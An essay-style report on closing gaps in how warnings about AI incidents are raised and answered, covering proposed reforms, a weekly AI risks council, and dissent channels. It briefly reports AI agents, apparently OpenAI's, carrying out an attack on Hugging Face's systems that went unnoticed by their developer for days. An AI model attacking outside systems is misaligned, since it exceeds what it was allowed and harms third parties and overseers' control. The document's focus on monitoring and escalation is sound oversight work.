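Hugging Face noticed the attack quickly because its own systems were the target, but identifying the attacker took longer. OpenAI had records of what its agents were doing but didn't connect them with the attack until four days after the disclosure. As in Israel, one group had seen something alarming and another had the information needed to interpret it. When a monitoring team hears of an unexplained intrusion, it can shorten this delay by immediately asking every major developer whether any of their agents were running at the time.

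### Reforms since the incidents

Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, partly to examine how the government handles cyber incidents that involve AI. The taskforce was also to consider whether anyone had broken the law, and whether the law suits AI systems that act by themselves. According to Information Age, the breach has strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. A legal deadline for reporting incidents could shorten the 29 days, but if it started when a company discovered an incident, it would not shorten the 54 days before the discovery. A law could address those by requiring companies to regularly review records of their agents' activity.

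In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US cyber defence agency from 2021 to 2025, proposes a weekly AI risks council. Technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to study incidents, near misses and new capabilities. Each week they would write a classified assessment of the most dangerous plausible explanations, the evidence for and against each, and the steps to take. The assessment would go to one White House official, who could order tests, call an emergency meeting or take the matter to the president.

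Easterly's agency had brought companies and officials together to share information about cyber threats. She thinks that effort lacked a regular schedule and consequences for what it found, so she insists on weekly meetings and a single accountable official. Her council would also bring together people who each hold part of the evidence. However, companies may be reluctant to describe their near misses in front of competitors. Weekly meetings would also be too infrequent for responding to an attack as short as the one on Hugging Face, so the official would need to be reachable by phone at night.

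### Answers, reasons and a second route

A person responsible for answering warnings would have helped in most of these cases. The 1992 task force wanted one official to be accountable for giving warnings, but someone should also be accountable for answering them. OpenAI's email might have been dealt with sooner if it had gone to such a person. In our ten-analyst team, the obvious recipient is the manager who can start an active analysis, with a deputy for nights and holidays. The team should also have a named contact and a direct phone number at each company and agency it might need to warn.

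A reply to a warning can be short, but a recipient who decides not to act should give the reason in writing and say what would change the decision. Before October 2023, an Israeli security service dismissed a source's tip about a large attack because it expected more intelligence to arrive if the plan was close to being carried out. That was a sensible reason, but anyone writing it down would have had to ask who was looking for that intelligence. The signals unit had cut its staff on Gaza in 2021 and stopped collecting at night and at weekends, and the attack came early on a Saturday morning.

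Under the staged scheme, the team expects about five active analyses a year and allows 40 personal escalations. Answering all 45 in writing, at 15 minutes each, would take the manager only about 11 hours a year. A greater difficulty is that a written refusal can end a manager's career if the disaster happens. Managers may protect themselves by approving everything or by giving reasons too vague to hold them to. A reviewer from outside the team could read a few refusals each year, including some that turned out well, and judge them on what the manager knew at the time.

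Rotating analysts through the reserve can resolve the dispute over separate units, because the reserve's hours stay protected and the people working them are still colleagues the other analysts know. They also bring recent material with them, which the head of the Israeli unit seems to have lacked. A large organisation can also afford a permanent unit, but should fill some of its posts with people on loan.

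Analysts also need a way to bypass a superior who won't listen. Hanauer and Connell recommend a formal dissent channel like the one in the US Foreign Service, which lets junior staff send differing views to senior officials without fear of retaliation. Such a channel might have carried the signals officer's emails past the people who called them imaginary. But Hanauer and Connell admit that it wouldn't make leaders more receptive, and the devil's advocate unit already had direct access to top leaders. Whoever receives a dissent should therefore have the same duty to answer it as the manager does.

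In a team of ten, the second route has to lead outside the team, perhaps to a member of the organisation's board. An analyst should normally use it only after the manager has refused or missed the deadline for an answer, so that the board member doesn't become a second manager. If the harm could become irreversible within days, the analyst should be able to contact both at once. The team can test both routes every quarter by sending a message marked as a drill and timing the reply.
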